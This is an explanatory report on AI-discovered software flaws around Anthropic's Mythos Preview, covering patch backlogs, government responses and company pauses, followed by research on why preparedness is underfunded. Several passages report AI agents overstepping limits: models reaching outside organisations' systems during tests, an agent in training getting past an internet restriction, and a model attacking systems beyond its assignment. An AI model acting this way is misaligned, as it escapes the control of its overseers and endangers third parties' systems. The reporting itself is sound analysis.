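Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which encrypts connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but each device stays vulnerable until somebody installs the new version.

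The table shows how many open-source flaws of all severities had reached each step.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

All these figures originally come from Anthropic's public dashboard. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the first two for May, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the next two. The November figures, from Anthropic (2026), also include flaws found by other Claude models. Some maintainers ask for findings before anyone has checked them, so 3,225 of the 5,087 reports skipped the second step.

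By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidate flaws as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably published patches without announcing them. Others were overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

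The first reason no longer applied by late August, when the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. In early September Anthropic knew of 421 patches, which would cover only 26% of those flaws even if none of the patches were for flaws reported later. Unannounced patches would raise that share, but it is probably low in large part because maintainers are overloaded.

Many confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them through its normal process. Some of the others were duplicates, but the company acknowledges that it has held back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

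### 217 patches or 629?

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of repairs. It counts 217 flaws marked as fixed, which is 0.57% of the candidates and only 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in making Anthropic's work look poor. But it took the count from Anthropic's own ledger, a public list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard.

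The ledger and the dashboard have not matched since they appeared. VulnCheck found 27 fixes in the ledger in June, and Garrity (2026) pointed out the discrepancy again in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | May to June | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

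The ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's policy of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. But the dashboard had counted 421 patches by early September, and in November, more than 45 days later, the ledger still showed only about half of them. Anthropic's glossary does not explain the rest of the gap.

The figure of 15 is therefore a poor measure of how much maintainers repaired in those two months. The dashboard's 208 is probably closer, although outsiders cannot check patches that the ledger does not identify.

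Both counts show the backlog growing, because Anthropic added 11,813 candidates over the same period.

| | Using the ledger | Using the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs recorded in two months | 15 | 208 |
| New candidates for each repair | 788 | 57 |
| Candidates without a recorded repair | 37,749 | 37,337 |
| Time to clear them at that pace | About 420 years | About 30 years |

The 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch are a better measure of the work ahead than the 37,000 candidates, which include false alarms, repeats and trivial bugs. At 208 patches every two months, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no new reports. Maintainers will reject some of those reports, which would shorten the time.

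VulnCheck seems to have misread the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. The firm took the rise as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

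The duplicates probably wasted maintainers' time in another way. Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unchecked reports by October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). In November, Anthropic counted 3,225 after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that were duplicates or that Anthropic later withdrew.

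### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic found in other people's open-source code. It leaves out the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing members had found in their own products by late May. Anthropic did not announce how many of these the members had repaired.

Mozilla provides the best evidence that early access to Mythos Preview led to repairs. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 and more than the whole ledger recorded by November. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Mozilla made these repairs before attackers could get the model, so they count as productive use of the delay.

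Other companies also published more patches than usual. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing member, contained more than five times its usual number of patches. Businesses using Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, but those repairs can't be credited to the restriction, because the product ran on Opus 4.7, which was already on sale. The results do show that companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can deal with confidential reports from outside.

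VulnCheck searched public advisories and Linux's change records and found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. Those 442 were only about 0.5% of the 93,450 flaws published that year.

Installation is the hardest step to measure. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the software security company Chainguard says that many of the flaws AI models find affect only old versions of a program. The maintainers may have fixed the code years ago without announcing a security problem, so tools that check for known flaws do not warn companies to update. Chainguard planned to publish about 50 such cases first, with patches for people who could not upgrade. It had collected more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches, and it considered reporting flaws responsibly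 a bigger obstacle than writing the patches. Chainguard sells products in this field, so it benefits if customers worry about old software.

### What the maintainers received

Maintainers' experience helps explain why thousands of reports produced only hundreds of patches. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with over 20 billion installations on devices such as phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes Mythos's first scan of curl, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, his team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

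Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had probably found the easier bugs first, and that curl was only one program. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind, so we can infer little about ordinary software from a poor result there.

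In October Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic doesn't check these reports first because checking had become the bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). In an earlier test, professional testers assessed 97 findings that the model had rated serious. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

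Curl joined the service and on 5 November received 45 reports of security flaws at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The results differ partly because they measure different things. Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, close to the success rate in Anthropic's own test, but only five described something an attacker could use. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw. In September, Garrity found a similar disagreement over severity. Among the flaws in the ledger with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

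The scanner also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. Stenberg's team thought an attack would be extremely difficult to carry out, but rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. A project that ignored AI reports to save time would have missed this flaw.

The volume of reports, from many sources besides Anthropic, has already made curl's handling of flaws less secure. Since 26 October the project has dealt with low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because its main developers were exhausted and hoped outsiders would help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before most people have the fixed version.

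Money has helped less than it might have, because most of what Anthropic offered was credits that can be spent only on using its models. In April it promised Glasswing up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The Atlantic Council reports that a month earlier, Anthropic and six other organisations had announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers check and repair flaws. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, including writing patches. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that credits are useful only to projects that already have people to do the work.

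### Schneier's doubts

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier suspected that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details, and he rejected the claim that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

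Some of this criticism has since been answered. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws by November, and their overload plausibly explains the slow start. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so outsiders can later check that the company did not change the details. But the ledger covers only 7,349 findings, about a fifth of the candidates, and most of those findings remain secret. Schneier's complaint about evidence therefore still applies to most of the candidates.

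The evidence that Mythos was better varies by task. Stenberg saw no great advantage when it was used to find flaws in curl, while Mozilla's results suggest a large one in Firefox. The evidence that it was better at carrying out attacks is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. Anthropic withheld the model because it could exploit flaws as well as find them, so Stenberg's experience only partly answers the case for restricting it.

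### When did the delay end?

How long the delay lasted depends on whether the question is about the public or about attackers. For the public, it lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with safeguards against misuse, although a US government directive soon interrupted access to it. At the start of June, Anthropic was still saying it had not developed strong enough safeguards for such a release.

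If the safeguards worked, Fable 5 gave attackers much less help than Mythos Preview would have. The delay would end for attackers when they could download a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, that lag suggests the delay would end between early August and early November. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but it did not say that these models would be open-weight.

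| What would end the delay | Likely date | Open-source patches known by about then |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | June 2026 | 97 (22 May) |
| Open-weight model, four months behind | Early August 2026 | 421 (early September) |
| Open-weight model, seven months behind | Early November 2026 | 629 (2 November) |
| Similar models at many other companies | December 2026 to June 2027 | |

The institute's estimate is general, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so a comparable open-weight model could take longer. But even by the November date, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The longer delay helped, since the number of known patches rose more than sixfold after May, but Anthropic sent almost 3,500 more reports over the same months.

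Anthropic has also found ways to help defenders without giving everyone the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5, a later version. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested patch, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted. These arrangements let defenders keep some of their advantage after the original restriction ended, at least until attackers have an equally good model.

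### Have attackers used the flaws?

There is little evidence that software flaws were repaired while Claude Mythos Preview was restricted. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck thinks the low number shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

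That conclusion goes too far, because defenders found the 442 flaws first. Anthropic would also hope to see a low rate of attacks on them if the restriction and the patches had worked, so the preparation paradox applies here too. The figure leaves out attacks through unreported flaws, which would be the main danger if attackers had a comparable model.

Restricting access did not prevent accidents at Anthropic. In July the company disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests it had set up incorrectly.

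## What have governments and AI developers done with warnings and pauses since 2025?

Governments and AI developers have mostly produced rules, new organisations and filters for AI models, and much less that a rural hospital or a small bank could use. The American government issued its main rule on software repairs three weeks early but was twelve days late in opening a centre to coordinate repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI had to stop again in September. In biology, the American government missed its own deadline for new rules on DNA orders, while scientists and DNA suppliers repaired a weakness in their screening software.

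### The June order and its deadlines

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had planned to issue an AI order in May, but technology executives reportedly objected to parts of it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026). The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days for most of the cyber defense work and 60 days to design a way to test new models.

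| What the order promised | Deadline | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directives on defending civilian federal computers | 2 July | First directive issued on 10 June |
| A clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws | 2 July | Announced on 14 July |
| Easier access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | 2 July | No known count of who received any |
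| Classified tests of AI models, and a voluntary framework for early government access | 1 August | Framework still in development on 29 July |

*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, describes a framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough at cyber attacks to qualify. Developers could then show such a model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. This resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but the developer and the government would choose the partners together. The order rules out any compulsory licence, so a developer could decline to take part.

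An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He said companies could fit the shorter review around their other preparations without delaying a release. If he is right, the review lets the government see a model early but gives no one else extra time to prepare.

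Senator Mark Warner thought relying on volunteers would put the banking system at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him the only change was a tighter deadline for the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent's claim is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of the shorter review.

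### Which flaws to repair first

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for defending civilian federal networks. Its directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, tells federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them leave the others until later. They have to consider four things:

- whether the affected system is open to the internet
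- whether attackers are already using the flaw
- whether an attack can be automated
- how much control a successful attacker would gain.

Suppose criminals are already using a flaw in an agency's public website to take over servers, and the agency has another flaw, not known to have been exploited, in a program on a few office computers. The website flaw comes first, even if the office flaw has gone unrepaired longer. In some cases the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair, since a patch does not remove someone who is already inside.

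Some such ranking is necessary because there are so many patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 batch, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load, and Microsoft credits AI tools with finding so many. Yet of the more than 4,000 Microsoft flaws that year, only 26, or fewer than one in 150, had entered CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue is a sensible place to start, although it records past attacks and can't be used to predict which flaw criminals will choose next.

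The directive binds only federal agencies. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, "strongly encourages" everyone else to do something similar. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave companies that sell those services to the government until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules.

### A warning without a date

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

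CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported the agencies' statement as a warning that models capable of wreaking havoc were months away from public availability. The agencies' own wording is vaguer. They predicted when AI would change cyber security but did not say when anyone would be able to download such a model, so an organisation could not use the statement to set a deadline for its repairs.

The agencies advised organisations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install patches faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, limit who can access critical systems, and rehearse how they would respond to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The statement provided no funding and imposed no obligations, so its value depends on whether organisations follow the advice.

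Many firms were already slow to fix security flaws. In a survey for the 2026 assessment by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, and sometimes within minutes. The survey may describe habits from before the June warning, so it isn't evidence that firms ignored the warning. The security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees closed or postponed reports of flaws without fully checking them, because they lacked the time.

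### Gold Eagle

The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to collect reports of flaws found with AI, remove duplicates and false alarms, and help get the most urgent patches written and installed. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. Reports arrive through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

When officials announced Gold Eagle, they said it was already receiving reports and ranking patches, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. They gave no numbers. In early September, the law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, still described the clearinghouse as ramping up.

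Most outside experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse would do much to find or check software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said researchers around the world would keep sending their reports straight to software maintainers. She also thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

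The experts were more hopeful about what happens after somebody writes a patch. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it could tell a water company which patch to install first, or how to protect a machine that nobody can patch. This would help with installation, which Anthropic's count of Glasswing repairs does not include.

Some of the critics have competing interests. Alex Stamos, who said there was "no need for the government to step in here", works for a company that sells AI security for code. Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, runs one of several private projects that coordinate repairs, although he was fairly positive about the government's role. Moussouris mainly wanted officials to record how quickly flaws were being repaired before Gold Eagle had any effect. That request is hard to fault whatever her interests, because without such a record nobody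 would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

Gold Eagle also depends on companies being willing to share what they know. A 2015 law protects firms that share information about cyber threats, and an official said the clearinghouse would be in serious difficulty without it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When Gold Eagle opened in July, those protections were due to expire on 30 September. Congress had passed a similar law before Y2K.

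### What reached small operators

Very little help seems to have reached small operators. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the order but said its success would depend on organisations of all sizes, including community banks, getting useful information and tools in time. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reports a June speech in which Andersen promised access to an AI platform within days but described it as a service for federal partners.

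The order provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with what Congress has already given them. White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources". A hospital with one computer technician could receive a list of urgent patches and still have nobody free to install them. Glasswing's June expansion added organisations in power, water and health care, but Anthropic arranged that itself.

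In October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that CISA was not part of it. Stamos had argued in August that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning operators about flaws. He wanted the administration to restaff the agency, which it had cut heavily, instead of building substitutes.

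### The suspension of Fable 5

The government also imposed a delay. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

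In late June, the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic used the time to build a new filter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the filter blocks the technique behind the government's concern, which Amazon had discovered and reported, more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the filter would block new ones.

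GovConWire reports that Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, including access to models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address" security risks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. But Fortune (2026) found it unclear exactly what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it did.

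Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the suspension did have a security drawback, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The government soon used a less drastic method, asking OpenAI to limit its model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

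### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Later that summer both companies paused some of their own work, after their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

| What the company paused | How long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August |
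| OpenAI: most other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, with no end date |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations by outside firms, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August |

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it strengthened its controls before going ahead with its GPT-6 Astra model. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to selected customers, and kept the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is a substantial effort, but Anthropic would have to show fewer failures for the move to count as a success.

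Outsiders have confirmed more about the accidents than about the fixes that followed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the OpenAI incident in late August, but those reports can't confirm that the safeguards OpenAI added afterwards worked.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI announced the broader pause within days and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. To its credit, OpenAI found that problem itself and acted before the release.

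The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. TNW reported that the model attacked systems outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase suggests that the underlying tendency had become worse, so OpenAI was relying more heavily on its filters and controls. The test does not show how the released product behaves with its filters on.

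It is harder to tell whether trouble recurred at Anthropic, because another hacking incident that the company disclosed in September may have happened before the pause. That month, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could eventually settle such questions.

### DNA orders, stockpiles and detection

The warning about biological risks came from the developers themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its strictest safeguards so far, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, also without claiming to have proved the danger.

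Companies that make DNA to order can add a defence outside the AI models by checking whether a customer is legitimate and whether the order matches a dangerous organism. Many already do this voluntarily. In 2024 the White House science office told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered the office to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. The deadline passed in August, and the office had still not published a replacement by the end of the year. During those months there were new warnings about AI, but the screening rules were less certain than before. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology law that still needed approval from the European Parliament and member states.

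Scientists and DNA suppliers made better use of a warning. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft discovered that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the orders. They kept the details confidential while they worked on a fix with the software's makers, and published only in October 2025. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, report that the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to remain harmful. The researchers judged harmfulness by computer and did not make the proteins, so the true figure is uncertain. Even so, suppliers had a better defence in use by the time the weakness became public, although the fix doesn't help where a supplier does not screen orders.

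Stockpiles and detection have mostly lost support over the same period. The US government cancelled its contract for a faster H5N1 vaccine in the same month that Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The administration also proposed cutting funding for CDC's wastewater monitoring from about $125 million to $25 million for 2026. This monitoring can reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor. Congress kept CDC's total budget about level, but the prospect of losing four-fifths of its funding makes it hard for a laboratory to hire.

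## Why do governments stop paying for preparation?

Governments stop paying for preparation mainly because it wins them few votes. Most voters say they want disasters prevented, but they rarely learn which politicians funded prevention, and their interest fades after each disaster. They also struggle to tell useful projects from wasteful ones. Officials receive many warnings that are not followed by a disaster, so ignoring some of them is reasonable. Most of the direct evidence concerns natural disasters in the United States, although the decline in health funding before COVID-19 fits the same explanations.

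### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party in nearly all of the 3,141 American counties. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each one. They separated relief, which is paid after a disaster (such as compensation to farmers for lost crops), from preparedness, which is spent beforehand (for example on flood control or hurricane planning). Because some counties always favour one party and some flood often, they compared each county with itself over time. They also removed national swings.

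When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote, even for large projects or those finished within one presidential term. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to aid for local governments for work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness in that form.

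Federal spending shifted toward relief, as these incentives suggest it would. Before the 1988 election the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents. But votes may not be the only reason. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, drew criticism for helping victims too slowly after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992, and its officials told Healy and Malhotra that the criticism had shifted the agency's attention to relief.

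Studies of other countries had similar findings. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans in French towns reduced the damage disasters did to local budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for the plans. In Brazil, voters did reward the president's party for preparing for drought, though less reliably than for relief, according to a study cited in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023). Gratitude for relief can also last. The German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods gained the chancellor's party 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and a quarter of that gain carried over to the next election, according to research quoted in *The Lasting Electoral Effects of Natural Disaster Responses* (Washington Monthly, 2011).

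Relief does not always win votes, however. The Republicans lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections, although the government had sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina. Herbert Hoover led the relief effort after the Mississippi flood of 1927, but he still lost over 10 points because of the flood when he ran for president the next year, according to PoliSciData's *Relief Didn't Save Hoover*.

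### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They calculated the savings for a single election cycle first:

1. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
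3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved for each dollar spent.

A levee lasts longer than one four-year cycle, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. The researchers assumed that protection loses 6% of its effect each year and that the interest rate is 4%. Together these reduce the value of the savings by about a third every four years. If the first savings come four years from now, the $7.37 is worth about $5.00 today. The next cycle's savings are worth $3.39, the following cycle's $2.30, and so on, for a total of about $15.

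The $15 figure is much less certain than people who quote it tend to suggest. The statistical margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably have saved less. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Climate Resiliency Report* puts the saving at $13 and mentions an accepted figure of $6. The Chamber is a business lobby and counts wider economic costs, so its $13 doesn't confirm the $15. Still, all these estimates are well above $1, so the government probably spent too little.

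### Do voters dislike prevention, or not notice it?

In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said government should give priority to disaster prevention and 20% said relief (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Prevention had a clear majority even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. These results suggest that Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure" is too strong.

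The survey also described imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Real voters have often agreed to pay for prevention too. Between 1990 and 2022, they approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. But eleven referendums is a small sample, and politicians held some of them just after a disaster, when voters were most likely to approve them.

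The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people whether each governor had increased spending on prevention or relief. In a real election, voters who received a relief cheque know about it, but few people read about a strengthened levee. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test this explanation. Politicians may make the problem worse. Gilens and colleagues cite other research which found that state legislators wrongly think their voters care more about relief, and this belief gives them little reason to advertise a new flood wall.

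In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish them for prevention spending, as long as the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. Many real projects would fail at least one of these conditions.

### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

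1. Before the public notices: the problem already exists and experts worry about it.
2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event frightens people, who expect a quick solution.
3. Realising the cost: people learn how much money or inconvenience a solution would require.
4. Decline: they become bored or discouraged, and another problem takes over the news.
5. Afterwards: few people pay attention, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

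Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea against the history of American federal agencies. They found that the government was most active in creating and reorganising agencies when public concern was highest or just afterwards. Governments therefore have a short time to start something new, but what they start can last much longer than the concern, as Taiwan's emergency powers did after SARS.

In New Orleans in late 2006, about a year after Katrina, 30% of residents put repairs to the flood defences among the city's two most urgent rebuilding tasks. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two figures exaggerate the fall because the first survey let people choose two priorities. If half of the 30% had ranked flood defences first, the comparable fall would be from 15% to 2%. Some residents may also have worried less because repairs were under way.

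After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger system of levees that it expected to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the system was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

Living through a disaster does not reliably make people want more preparation. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those affected by disasters were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. Telling people how much a project would cost and how much damage it would prevent did change their support.

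In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that Congress talked more about reducing future damage after earthquakes, and more about relief after hurricanes. He attributed much of the difference to earthquake scientists and engineers, who were well organised and had proposals ready when an earthquake got politicians' attention. Hurricanes had no comparable group. Without one, politicians may lose interest before anyone has worked out what to ask for.

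### Why a useful project can look suspicious

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how even fully rational voters can end up with too little prevention. In the model, only the politician knows how likely a disaster is. Voters also cannot tell which politicians are corrupt and profit from building contracts.

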